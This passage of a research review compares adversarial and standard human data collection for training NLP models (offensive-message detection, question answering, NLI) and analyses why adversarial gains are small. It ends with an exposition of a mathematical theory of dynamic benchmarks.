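| 800 adversarial | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0* | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| 1,600 adversarial | 78.9 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0* | 55.5 |
| 2,400 adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 |

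\* Zero by construction, because these tests contain only messages that this model had marked as safe.

Adversarial data helped a great deal on the adversarial tests. As in question answering, part of the gap comes from the test design, because the standard models shared the Wikipedia training data with the models that workers had fooled. But more standard data would probably not have closed the gap. On the third round's messages, training with 800 adversarial messages scored 32.1, while training with 2,400 standard ones scored 13.7. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18% of the standard messages, and the original model could already catch swearing. Those words appeared in 1 to 3% of the adversarial messages, which relied more on negation and on figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

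After one round, the two conditions were within a point of each other on both of the other tests. After three rounds, the adversarial model was 4.3 points behind on the standard test and 4.1 points behind on the Wikipedia test. In the twenty-round NLI experiment, by contrast, adversarial data did better as the rounds went on.

The adversarial model lost because of false alarms. For every 100 offensive comments in the Wikipedia test, the final adversarial model caught 86 and wrongly flagged about 35 safe ones, while the final standard model caught 82 and wrongly flagged about 18. The researchers chose each model's threshold for flagging a message using validation data of the same kind as its training data. Adversarial messages look innocent, so a threshold that catches them is likely to be low, which produces false alarms on ordinary text. The adversarial model might have lost less with a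 threshold chosen on ordinary messages.

None of these tests is out-of-distribution for both kinds of data, so the experiment mainly shows how well each kind carries over to the other. Adversarial data carried over much better: after three rounds, the model trained on it trailed by 4.3 points on the standard test, while the model trained on standard data trailed by 25.8 points on the adversarial test. Some of the carry-over may come from the safe messages, which had the same source in both conditions, so a model could score well partly by learning to recognize small talk.

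The adversarial messages also took far more attempts. In the first round, 74% of workers' messages got past the models, but only 31% did in the second and 18% in the third. At those rates, 3,000 successful messages take about 10,000 attempts.

### Hate speech, images and robots

Researchers have built adversarial datasets for hate speech and for visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image. A search found no study in either area, or in sentiment analysis, that also collected an equal number of ordinary examples. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that accuracy on HateCheck, a set of constructed tests for hate speech detectors, rose from 60% to 95% over four adversarial rounds. Each round also enlarged the training set, so ordinary messages might have produced some of the same gain. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*,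 Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) controlled for size by adding 800 German examples from one round at a time, but every round was adversarial.

One robotics study does include a comparison with ordinary data, though it uses "adversarial" in another sense. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), one person demonstrates a task to a robot while a second person disturbs the scene. A model trained with about 20% disturbed data was more robust than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, whether or not the scene changed during the test. Recording took about the same time per frame but required two people instead of one. Nobody was trying to fool a model, so the result supports varied demonstrations more than a model in the loop.

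### A second randomized experiment in question answering

For *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned workers to twenty ways of writing questions about Wikipedia passages and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. In eighteen of them, a question generator helped the workers. The other two were plain standard and plain adversarial collection. The model in the loop was the large version of ELECTRA, which the researchers had trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* sets and machine-written adversarial questions. They then trained a new ELECTRA model on each set of 2,000 questions. These are the F1 scores for the two plain conditions:

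| Test set | Standard | Adversarial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 | −0.7 |
| BiDAF-adversarial | 43.5 | 53.0 | +9.5 |
| BERT-adversarial | 28.3 | 34.2 | +5.9 |
| RoBERTa-adversarial | 21.1 | 26.9 | +5.8 |
| MRQA (average of 12 datasets) | 52.0 | 58.8 | +6.8 |

The MRQA result conflicts with that of Kaushik and colleagues, who also assigned writers at random but found that adversarial data usually did worse on these datasets. Here, adversarial data did at least slightly better on all twelve. The largest gains were on SearchQA, from 16.5 to 36.6, and DROP, from 28.1 to 43.4. Scores on the other ten were 4.7 points higher on average.

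Validators confirmed a model error on only 1.86% of the adversarial questions (about 37 in 2,000), compared with 0.63% of the standard questions (about 13). Two dozen extra model errors are unlikely to explain a gain of 6.8 points. The benefit more likely came from how people write when they are trying to beat a strong model, whether or not they succeed.

This also made the adversarial questions cheap. Base pay was the same, workers took only 7.5% longer per question, and the researchers rarely had to pay the bonus. They also added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set. Training on the standard set, which then had 4,000 questions, gave a score of 56.1 on MRQA, below the 58.8 from 2,000 adversarial questions alone. When both sets included the SQuAD questions, the gap between the two conditions was 4.0 points.

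Several differences could explain why the two randomized experiments disagree:

- **Amount of data.** Bartolo and colleagues point out that their training sets are small, and suggest that adversarial data helps most in that case because it is more diverse. With five questions on each of 10,000 passages, the earlier experiment would have had training sets of about 10,000 even if only one question in five fooled the model. But small amounts did not favor adversarial data in the NLI experiment with ten paragraphs, where standard data led for the first four rounds.
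- **The model being trained.** With the random subset, adversarial data cost BERT about 3 points and RoBERTa about 1, and here ELECTRA gained 6.8. Larger models also made better use of ANLI than smaller ones did.
- **Choice of passages.** The earlier experiment favored passages where questions had fooled the model, and *Models in the Loop* did not.

Training ELECTRA on 2,000 questions from each group in the earlier experiment would test the first of these directly. Until someone runs that test, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that the earlier drop in performance on ordinary tests holds generally.

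### Workers with a question generator

The other eighteen conditions used BART as the generator, a 2019 language model trained to write a question for a given passage and answer. A worker marked an answer, asked for a suggestion, and could then accept, edit or ignore it. In six conditions, software also suggested the answer.

The researchers showed workers one of three kinds of suggestion: the questions that the generator rated most likely, those that the question answering model answered worst, or those about which that model was least confident. They also varied the generator's training data. With a generator trained only on SQuAD, they tested all three kinds both with and without a model in the loop. Together with the conditions without suggestions, this gives four matched pairs of datasets. The table shows average F1 on MRQA.

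| Suggestions shown | Standard | Adversarial | Standard + 2,000 SQuAD | Adversarial + 2,000 SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| Most likely | 53.6 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| Answered worst by the model | 54.3 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| Model least confident | 53.2 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

Adversarial data still leads in every pair when workers have assistance, by 4.2 points on average without the SQuAD questions and by 2.3 with them. It also leads in every pair on all three *Beat the AI* tests, but on SQuAD itself each method leads in two of the four pairs. The gap is smallest where workers saw the suggestions that the model answered worst, as one would expect, since the model had influenced the questions in both conditions of that pair.

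The four pairs are also a check on the first result, since each used separately collected questions. Scores on DROP improved in all four, by 6.5 to 15.3 points. Scores on SearchQA did not improve in every pair and fell by 6.6 points in one, so the 20-point gain in the plain comparison was probably partly luck. On the other ten datasets, the gains were 4.7, 3.4, 0.8 and 4.6 points. The size of any one gap is uncertain because the researchers report no repeated training runs for these scores and each condition had about 78 writers.

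Assistance saved time and raised the fooling rate, though the largest effects come from different conditions. Compared with plain collection of the same kind:

| Condition | Seconds per question | Fooling rate | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no help | 57.2 | 0.63% | 52.0 |
| Standard, most likely suggestions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 53.6 |
| Adversarial, no help | 61.5 | 1.86% | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, fastest condition | 38.5 | 5.63% | 55.9 |
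| Adversarial, highest fooling rate | 56.3 | 9.53% | 55.5 |

The fastest adversarial condition took 37% less time per question than plain adversarial collection. The condition with the highest fooling rate fooled the model five times as often as plain collection but was only 8% faster. A third condition came close to the best result on both measures, at 44.2 seconds per question and a fooling rate of 9.46%. Workers in that condition spent 668 seconds for each confirmed model error, compared with 4,863 seconds without assistance.

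Higher fooling rates did not go with higher MRQA scores in Bartolo and colleagues' results, although they treat a higher fooling rate as a sign of better training data. The three adversarial conditions with the lowest fooling rates had the three highest MRQA averages, and none of the fifteen assisted adversarial sets matched the unassisted adversarial set's score of 58.8.

Assistance did help on the harder adversarial tests. The best assisted set scored 40.3 on the test written against BERT, 6.1 points more than plain adversarial data. However, its generator was trained on questions from *Beat the AI*, the same dataset the test comes from, so some of the gain may come from passing the style of those questions on to the new ones. The generator is worth using to build a hard test set, but it offers little benefit for training data on ordinary questions beyond saving time.

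### Machine-written examples and newer models

The automated NLI loop that Kazoom and colleagues built in 2026 replaces the writers altogether, but one of the study's baselines resembles standard collection. In that version the system skips the check for errors and keeps machine-written hypotheses whether or not the trained model gets them right. These are the accuracies for RoBERTa-base:

| Training data | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
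|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on SNLI | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| GNLI, 685,000 machine-written examples not aimed at any model | 89.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 |
| System without the check for errors | 89.2 | 76.9 | 66.5 |
| System without the three judges | 91.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| Full system | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

Selecting examples that the model got wrong added between 3.5 and 5.5 points, including on MultiNLI, whose genres differ from the photo captions in SNLI. In the human question answering experiment, training on a subset of questions that had fooled the model gave worse results on ordinary tests than training on a random subset. These findings are compatible because the machine system mixes its selected errors with original training data and discards any hypothesis on which a judge disagrees. Kazoom and colleagues do not say whether the version without the error check was trained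 on the same number of examples.

Some of the baselines are hard to believe. The starting model scored 75% on ANLI after training on SNLI, but the larger version of RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored between 28 and 43% on the three ANLI rounds in tests by Stacey and colleagues. The 17-point gain on MultiNLI also depends on an unusually low starting score. The other four models in the study, including Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from 2025, started between 62 and 68% and gained just under 5 points each. The study also gives two different MultiNLI scores for RoBERTa-base trained on paraphrased examples, 50.0 and 68.4%. The full system's advantage over paraphrasing is 22 points if the first score is used, but only 3.6 if the second is. It is therefore safer to assume a gain of a few points over other machine-written data than to rely on the headline figure.

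Unlike people writing adversarial examples, the generator also isn't given the trained model's answers, so it can't adjust to exploit a weakness, and only the selection of examples is adversarial. *Models in the Loop* had nearly the reverse arrangement, in which people tried to fool the model and almost never succeeded, but still produced better training data. Machine-written hypotheses are also about twice as long as SNLI's (16 to 17 words against 7 or 8), which may itself affect what a model learns from them.

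Other recent work tests models before and after adversarial training but doesn't compare them with models trained without an adversary. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to protect its user's interests against an adversary, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 92.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 57.8% to 60.4% on the harder MATH-500, and from 61.6% to 63.9% on a test of choosing story endings. These scores suggest that the training did not harm performance on unrelated tasks, but they come from a single run, and the same amount of training without an adversary might have raised them just as much.

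A search for work published since 2023 found no study that repeats the randomized human experiments with a current language model. The closest is the 2025 experiment by Stacey and colleagues with GPT-4o-mini, which tested only the selection of existing examples. It is still unknown whether a current model would learn more from people trying to fool it than from people who are not.

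## Why the gains are small: evidence from the examples themselves

On ordinary tests, models trained on adversarial data have scored from 10 points below to 7 points above models trained on the same amount of standard data, and most of the differences are small or negative. The examples suggest several reasons. Workers may write too many questions of the kinds that a model finds hard. Collecting examples that a model gets wrong may also collect workers' mistakes, and some failures may be specific to one trained copy of the model. Removing annotation artifacts may matter less than researchers hoped. A model that has already learned from a large ordinary dataset may also have little left to gain on ordinary tests. Several of these reasons can be true at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

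### Workers change what they ask about

In their randomized experiment, Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in matched validation sets of 1,130 questions each. These are the shares for the questions written against BERT and their standard counterparts:

| First word | Standard set | Random subset | Fooled subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 36.8% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| Who | 19.5% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
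| When | 13.1% | 9.1% | 4.4% |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers who noticed this had a reason to stop asking for them. But less than half of the fall in "when" questions (from 148 to 103) came from workers writing fewer of them. The rest (from 103 to 50) came from discarding questions that BERT answered correctly. With ELECTRA in the loop, questions about dates fell similarly, from 15.3% of the standard set to 10.8% of the random subset and 5.9% of the subset that fooled ELECTRA.

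The evidence on numerical reasoning is less consistent. In samples of 100 questions, Kaushik and colleagues found 7 that required it in the standard set, 18 in BERT's random subset and 11 in its fooled subset. The counts for ELECTRA were 10, 9 and 8, so workers facing ELECTRA did not write more numerical questions. Scores on DROP, which is full of numbers, partly fit this difference. RoBERTa gained about 14 points there from the random subset written against BERT and about 7 from the one written against ELECTRA. The second gain came without an increase in numerical questions in the samples, so something else about the adversarial questions must have helped too.

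Despite these changes, the adversarial questions were only slightly harder for the models that workers were trying to fool. BERT gave the exact answer to 29.6% of the test questions in its random subset and 32.5% of the standard ones. For ELECTRA, the figures were 40.2% and 44.8%. Even these gaps are probably too large, because questions that fooled the model are overrepresented in the random subset. Both models had been trained on Google queries and already did poorly on ordinary crowdworker questions, so many of the questions in the fooled subsets may have been ordinary too.

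Changing the mix of question types in the training data can raise the score on one test and lower it on another, depending on how common each type is in the test. Suppose training on adversarial data lowers the error rate on numerical questions by 15 percentage points and raises it on all others by 2. The score then falls by 0.3 points on a test that is 10% numerical (0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.3), but rises by 8.2 points on one that is 60% numerical. The score is unchanged when about 12% of the test is numerical.

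In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues also found fewer "when" questions in the adversarial sets, and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers. They measured the longest run of words that each question shared with its passage. If a passage states that "the harbor board reopened it in 1906", the question "When did the harbor board reopen the lighthouse?" shares three words in a row with it, and a model can find the answer by matching them. "From what year could ships rely on the light again?" gives the model much less to match. The longest shared run averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the sets written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

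Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 42% of those from Natural Questions, but for only 8% of those written to fool the BiDAF model. Workers evidently avoided these easy questions, which are common in ordinary tests.

Yet this avoidance doesn't explain the losses very well. Most of the fall in word overlap had already happened with BiDAF, the weakest model, in the loop. Training on those questions lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by only 2.8 points and raised its score on Natural Questions. With RoBERTa in the loop, overlap hardly fell further, but the loss on SQuAD grew to 10.7 points. RoBERTa apparently doesn't need many word-matching questions in training to answer them in a test. The need to combine several facts or use outside knowledge increased with the strength of the model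 in the loop, so it explains the growing losses better.

The mix of reasoning types in ANLI changed from round to round. Nie and colleagues had an expert label 500 development examples per round, and numerical reasoning appeared in 38%, 32% and then 10% of them. Inferences that depend on word meaning, such as synonyms and antonyms, rose from 13% to 27%. Retraining the model may have caused some of this change, but the third round also added new kinds of passage, including news and fiction.

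Kaushik and colleagues assigned writers at random, so their experiment shows that the adversarial task changed what people asked about. Their evidence that this change lowered scores on ordinary tests is only correlational. A direct test would select standard questions to match the adversarial set's mix of question types, then train a model on each set. If the model trained on the matched standard questions did equally badly on ordinary tests, the mix of types would be responsible.

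### Saving failures also saves mistakes

Suppose workers write 1,000 questions and mark the wrong answer for 50 of them. The model almost never gives the same wrong answer, so all 50 count as having fooled it. If it also misses 30% of the 950 valid questions, that adds 285. In total, 335 questions fool the model, and 15% of them are mislabeled, compared with 5% of all the questions written. If a better model missed only 10% of the valid questions, 34% of the questions that fooled it would be mislabeled (50 out of 145).

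The *Beat the AI* sets show a pattern of this kind. Bartolo and colleagues called a question answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. This was true of 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% of those written against BERT and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. If a fixed share of all attempts is bad, its share of the successful ones is that figure divided by the fooling rate. Assuming that 7% of attempts are bad gives the last column:

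| Model in the loop | Fooling rate | Unanswerable, observed | Unanswerable, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 12% | 12% |
| BERT | 47.1% | 15% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 17% | 16% |

The fit is close, although the 7% was chosen to produce it. Workers could have been equally careless with all three models and still produced a larger share of bad questions against the stronger ones. But validators would also fail more often on valid questions that were harder, and Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that their check discards some valid questions.

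ANLI had a larger gap between apparent and confirmed failures. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but verifiers confirmed model errors on only 18.3% of all examples, so 38% of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. In rounds 2 and 3, about half were unconfirmed. Verification evidently removed most of the bad examples, since an expert who read the confirmed development examples considered only 3 to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

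Kaushik and colleagues had validators check only about 20% of the questions, and discarded a worker's output if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong. A worker with a 10% error rate would usually have passed, and the errors would have been concentrated among the questions that fooled the model. Some questions that broke the rules also survived, including a few about the passage as a text rather than about what it says.

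The closest to causal evidence is an experiment by Stacey and colleagues, in which adding misclassified SNLI examples slightly lowered accuracy. The formula explains why 54% of those examples had doubtful labels, compared with 4% in SNLI generally, if the model's predictions disagree with about 7% of SNLI's labels, a typical error rate for that dataset. However, the misclassified examples were also harder, and the experiment did not separate the effect of difficulty from that of bad labels.

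Mislabeling can't be the only reason for the lack of gains, because the twenty-round experiment used only verified training examples and still showed no improvement on other premises. To measure how much mislabeling matters in question answering, researchers could have several people check every question in a fooled subset, then train one model on the confirmed questions and another on an equal number drawn from the whole subset. Doing the same with standard questions would show whether checking helps adversarial data more.

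### Why the random subset trains better models

The random subset gave better results than the fooled subset even though the two have much in common. BERT's fooled training set contains 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, an average of 3.3 of the five questions on each passage. A random draw from each passage's five questions would therefore consist of at least 66% fooling questions. Replacing only about a third of the questions reduced BERT's average loss on the MRQA datasets from 10 points to 3, and RoBERTa's from about 6 to about 1.

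That third consists of questions that BERT answered, which restore some of what selection removed. If "when" questions make up 4.4% of the other two thirds, as they do in the fooled subset, they must make up nearly a fifth of this third for the random subset's total to reach 9.1%. The answered questions are also less likely to be mislabeled. In the invented example above, where 15% of the fooled subset was mislabeled, a set of two thirds fooling questions and one third answered ones would be 10% mislabeled.

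Scores on BERT's fooled test set give some idea of which benefit matters more. If the mix of questions were the whole explanation, a model trained on the fooled subset should do best on a test made of the same kind of question. These are exact match scores on that test, with the standard deviation over ten training runs in brackets:

| Model trained | On the fooled subset | On the random subset |
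|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.4 (5.1) | 37.7 (2.7) |
| ELECTRA | 40.2 (4.6) | 42.1 (2.7) |
| RoBERTa | 49.2 (0.5) | 48.0 (0.4) |

BERT and ELECTRA did slightly worse with the fooled subset than with the random subset, even on fooling questions, and their scores varied widely from run to run, so they seem to have had trouble learning from it at all. RoBERTa's results are steadier and probably more informative. Training on the fooled subset instead of the random one raised its score on fooling questions by 1 point but lowered its score on ordinary tests by more than 4 points. Bad labels should have lowered both scores, so for RoBERTa the missing easy questions look like the more important cause.

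Since the two subsets share writers, passages and size, the comparison is causal evidence that selecting questions that fooled the model lowered performance on ordinary tests. It is much less certain how much of the loss came from the mix of questions, bad labels or unstable training. Researchers could test this by changing two copies of a subset of questions that fooled the model. In one, they would replace a third of the questions with easy standard ones. In the other, they would replace only the mislabeled questions with valid ones that also fooled the model.

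### Failures of one trained copy

Two copies of a model trained on the same data with different random seeds make somewhat different mistakes. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model in the loop ten times and tested the new copies on the questions that the original had missed, where the original's exact match score was 0% by construction. On the validation questions, the new copies averaged 19.7% exact match for BERT, 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF.

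About a fifth of the questions written against BERT therefore exposed a mistake that another BERT would not have made. These questions are still good training data, but they are ordinary questions that took the extra effort of adversarial collection. Such accidental failures could help explain why training on the questions that fooled the model helps less than researchers hoped, but not why it helps less than training on standard questions.

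Other mistakes are specific to a type of model. In the last two rounds of ANLI, Nie and colleagues had several copies of RoBERTa in the loop and chose one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit a flaw in one copy. But RoBERTa models trained on the same data as those copies scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds' test sets, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, trained on almost the same data, scored 32.6% and 33.4%, about the same as guessing, so it did not share RoBERTa's tendency to choose the wrong label.

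*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading* (2022) cites a warning by Kiela and colleagues that adversarial data might depend too heavily on the model used to collect it, which could limit how well it transfers to other models. This seems to be a minor problem in question answering, since RoBERTa learned almost as much from questions written against BiDAF as from questions written against RoBERTa.

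Bartolo and colleagues suggest using a group of models in the loop to reduce dependence on any one copy. If a question must fool every model in the group, this can raise the share of mislabeled questions, which makes careful checking more important. Suppose 15 of 100 fooling questions are mislabeled and a second copy correctly answers 20 of the valid ones. Dropping those 20 leaves 15 mislabeled questions out of 80, or about 19%.

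The retraining experiment is good causal evidence that chance affects which questions count as failures, but it is only suggestive about transfer, because nobody compared models trained with and without the accidental failures. Researchers could do this with existing data by training one model on checked questions that every copy misses, a second on an equal number that only the original missed, and a third on standard questions about the same passages.

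### Fewer artifacts without better transfer

Wallace and colleagues compared the text from their three conditions, after reducing each set to 6,911 examples, to see whether adversarial writing had weakened annotation artifacts. The task had two labels, entailment and not entailment.

| Measure | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
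| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailment among hypotheses with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The dynamic set's vocabulary was only modestly larger. Its hypothesis-only accuracy was 5.7 points lower than the no-model set's, but part of that drop comes from a more even split between the labels. Always guessing the more common label would be right about 58.5% of the time in the no-model set and 54.6% in the dynamic set. Hypothesis-only accuracy therefore beat that baseline by 16.9 points in the no-model set and 15.1 in the dynamic set, a drop of only 1.8 points. In the static set, the margin was 13.0 points.

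The word overlap artifact nearly disappeared in the dynamic set. In the no-model set, entailment was the label for 54.2% of the high-overlap hypotheses and 41.5% of all hypotheses, so overlap was a useful cue. In the dynamic set, the two figures were 47.3% and 45.4%. Weakening the artifact in the new training data was not enough to help on HANS, which tests for exactly this shortcut, probably because the new examples were too few to outweigh the standard data the model had already seen.

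Artifacts and variety also don't explain the order of the three conditions on the expert-written test. The static set had the lowest hypothesis-only accuracy but trained a worse model than the dynamic set. It was also slightly more repetitive than the no-model set by the similarity measure, yet trained a better model. Length and reading level rise in the same order as the test scores, but so many properties changed together that this evidence is only correlational.

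Bowman and colleagues' comparison of writing procedures, none with a model in the loop, comes closer to isolating the effect of artifacts. The table shows hypothesis-only accuracy and RoBERTa's SuperGLUE score for the plain procedure and the three variants that use the usual three labels.

| Procedure | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Whole paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 70.3 |
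| Editing a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |

Under the plain procedure, 231 of the 255 hypotheses that contained "never" were contradictions. When annotators edited a copy of the premise, the strongest cue was the word "years", and only 135 of the 239 hypotheses that contained it had the label associated with it. This editing procedure left the fewest artifacts and gave the lowest SuperGLUE score of the four procedures. On the expert-written GLUE diagnostic, all three variants also scored 5 to 9 points below the plain procedure.

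Bowman and colleagues suggest that an empty text box encourages creativity that is useful for training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Their experiment is fairly strong evidence that reducing artifacts is not enough to improve transfer. Artifacts may still be harmful, though, because editing also changed the length of the hypotheses and their similarity to the premise.

Adversarial writing also leaves many of the old artifacts in place. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI's hypotheses without the passages and tested it on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone. It reached 52% and 55% accuracy on the two development sets, compared with 62% after training on hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI. Guessing gives about 35%. Many of the cues that give away the label in ANLI evidently also do so in MultiNLI, so a training set without such cues might even lower MultiNLI scores.

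To isolate the effect of artifacts, researchers could delete examples from a standard dataset until a hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing, then compare the result with the same dataset after an equal number of random deletions. Both sets would then have the same writers and procedure.

### What ordinary data already supplies

A model trained on a large ordinary dataset may already have learned most of what ordinary tests require before researchers add new questions. The table gives exact match, averaged over the twelve MRQA datasets, for the models that Kaushik and colleagues trained on their original 23,100 examples with or without 11,330 new questions. It omits ELECTRA because, in one row, the paper prints the same scores for ELECTRA as for BERT on ten of the twelve datasets, probably by mistake.

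| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Original + standard questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |
| Original + random subset | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Original + fooled subset | 29.3 | 42.2 |

RoBERTa gained only 1.1 points from the new standard questions, so there was little room for the adversarial ones to do better. BERT gained 15.2 points from the same questions. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text, which may have already taught it much of what BERT had to learn from the new questions.

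But the fooled subset lowered RoBERTa's average by 4.4 points even when combined with twice as many original examples. In *Beat the AI*, adding adversarial questions to SQuAD did not lower the score on SQuAD, probably because the test questions came from the same source as the ordinary training data. On validation questions from the same source as the original examples here, RoBERTa scored 41.4 after training on the fooled subset alone, 72.6 after training on both and 73.5 after training on the original examples alone. Adding the original examples thus prevented almost all of the loss on their own source, but not on the other sources in MRQA. Adversarial questions also made up about a third of the training set here, compared with a tenth in *Beat the AI*.

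Ordinary data can improve calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) found that training only on adversarial data worsened calibration, especially on ambiguous inputs, and that combining adversarial with ordinary data reduced the problem. Verification may contribute, because it tends to discard examples on which people disagree, so the model is rarely trained on cases where it should be uncertain.

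*Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023) uses "adversarial" for examples that resemble each other but have different labels. Moderate numbers of them made BERT more robust when the training set also contained more diverse examples, while adding similar examples with the same label helped little. Nobody wrote these examples to fool a model, so the result supports mixing only by analogy.

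The comparison of added questions is causal evidence about the questions, because their writers were randomly assigned and each set was the same size. The evidence about pretraining is only suggestive, since BERT and RoBERTa differ in more than the amount of text they learned from. A cleaner test would use one model saved at several stages of pretraining, train each version on between zero and 100,000 ordinary examples, and then add the same number of adversarial or standard questions. If ordinary data is what limits the gains, the benefit of both kinds of new question should shrink as the amount of ordinary data grows.

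## A mathematical model of repeated adversarial collection

Experiments with shared passages and random assignment can isolate the effect of one round of adversarial collection, but repeating the process many times is expensive. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) modeled repeated collection mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They proved that fitting three models in sequence and combining their predictions by vote can greatly reduce errors, and that continuing beyond three may add little.

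### The loop and its assumptions

The risk of a model h on a distribution P, written R_P(h), is the probability that h mislabels a case drawn from P. The target distribution D covers all the cases that matter, and standard collection supplies the starting distribution D₀.

Real training is imperfect, so Shirali and colleagues describe it with a number ε. An ε-approximate risk minimizer is a training procedure that, given any distribution, returns a model whose risk there is at most ε above the lowest achievable. For the main results they also assume that some available model makes no errors on D, so each trained model has a risk of at most ε on its own training data. The loop then runs as follows:

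1. Researchers fit a model h₀ to D₀.
2. Annotators return a perfectly representative sample of the cases in D that the model gets wrong.
3. Researchers mix these errors in equal parts with D₀ and the errors of all earlier models, and fit the next model to the mixture.
4. After the last round, all the models vote on each case.

Step 2 is equivalent to an ideal fooled subset, in which all labels are correct and each kind of error appears at its true frequency. A "round" means fitting a model, so three rounds include only two data collections.

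The errors that remain at a risk of ε can be important. For example, a filter that classifies 95% of messages correctly could still miss every insult that avoids swear words. The aim is therefore a risk far below ε.

### What three rounds guarantee

If training is perfect (ε = 0), each model is right about every case that an earlier model got wrong. No two models share an error, so if three models vote, at most one is wrong and the majority is always right. The latest model alone has no such guarantee. At most 1/α models in the sequence can have a risk above α, but this bound allows up to 20 models with a risk above 5%, and the latest could be one of them.

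With imperfect training, the models' errors can overlap, but only a little. Suppose ε = 0.1 and D₀ is the same as D:

- h₀ misses at most 10% of cases.
- h₁ trains on a mixture that is half ordinary cases and half h₀'s errors. It misses at most 10% of the mixture, so it misses at most 20% of either half. Both h₀ and h₁ are therefore wrong on at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases.
- h₂ trains on three equal parts and misses at most 30% of any one. It shares at most 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% with h₀ and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% with h₁.

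The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 2 + 3 + 6 = 11% of cases. In general the bound is 11ε², which Shirali and colleagues write as O(ε²), meaning proportional to ε² with the constant left out. At ε = 0.1, three rounds therefore guarantee only a risk of at most 11%, which is worse than the first model's 10%. Without the constant, the figure would be 1%.

The 11 is larger than necessary, because the three overlaps cannot all reach their maximum together. For example, if h₁ misses 20% of ordinary cases, it must be right on every case h₀ missed to keep its average error within 10%. Allowing for such trade-offs lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6%.

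### Why later rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also proved that more rounds cannot guarantee a risk below order ε². For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and the votes, some cases have a risk of at least ε²/8.

In an example of their construction, ε = 0.1 and there are 800 equally likely cases. The first model misses cases 1 to 20, the second misses case 1 and 19 new ones, and so on for twenty models. Every model misses case 1, and the training procedure never requires a correction. Case 1 makes up one twentieth of each batch of errors, so a later model that misses it has a 5% error rate on that batch. On ordinary data, each model misses 20 of 800 cases, or 2.5%. Both error rates are within the 10% that the training procedure allows.

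The twenty-first model can then be an exact copy of the first. Its training data consists of the ordinary data and twenty batches of errors, all equal in size. It misses all of the first batch, 5% of each of the other nineteen and 2.5% of the ordinary data. Its average error rate is therefore (100 + 19 × 5 + 2.5) / 21 = 9.4%. A model can lose everything gained from the first batch and still meet the standard, because each batch makes up a smaller share of the training data as more are added. Voting among the models cannot correct case 1, because they all miss it. Case 1 makes up 1/800 of the distribution, or 0.125%.

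At ε = 0.1, the risk after three rounds is guaranteed to be at most 6%, and the lower bound is 0.125%. A later round could therefore reduce the risk many times over without contradicting the theorem, so "no benefit after three rounds" understates the room for progress.

### The distance between distributions

When the starting and target distributions differ, the three-round bound becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d is a distance between them:

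d = sup |P_D₀(h ≠ h′) − P_D(h ≠ h′)|

Any two available models disagree at some rate on each distribution, and the distance d is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce. Two NLI models that differ only in how they handle numbers might disagree on 1% of photo captions and 21% of football reports, which would make d at least 0.2. The measure comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which includes an extra factor of 2.

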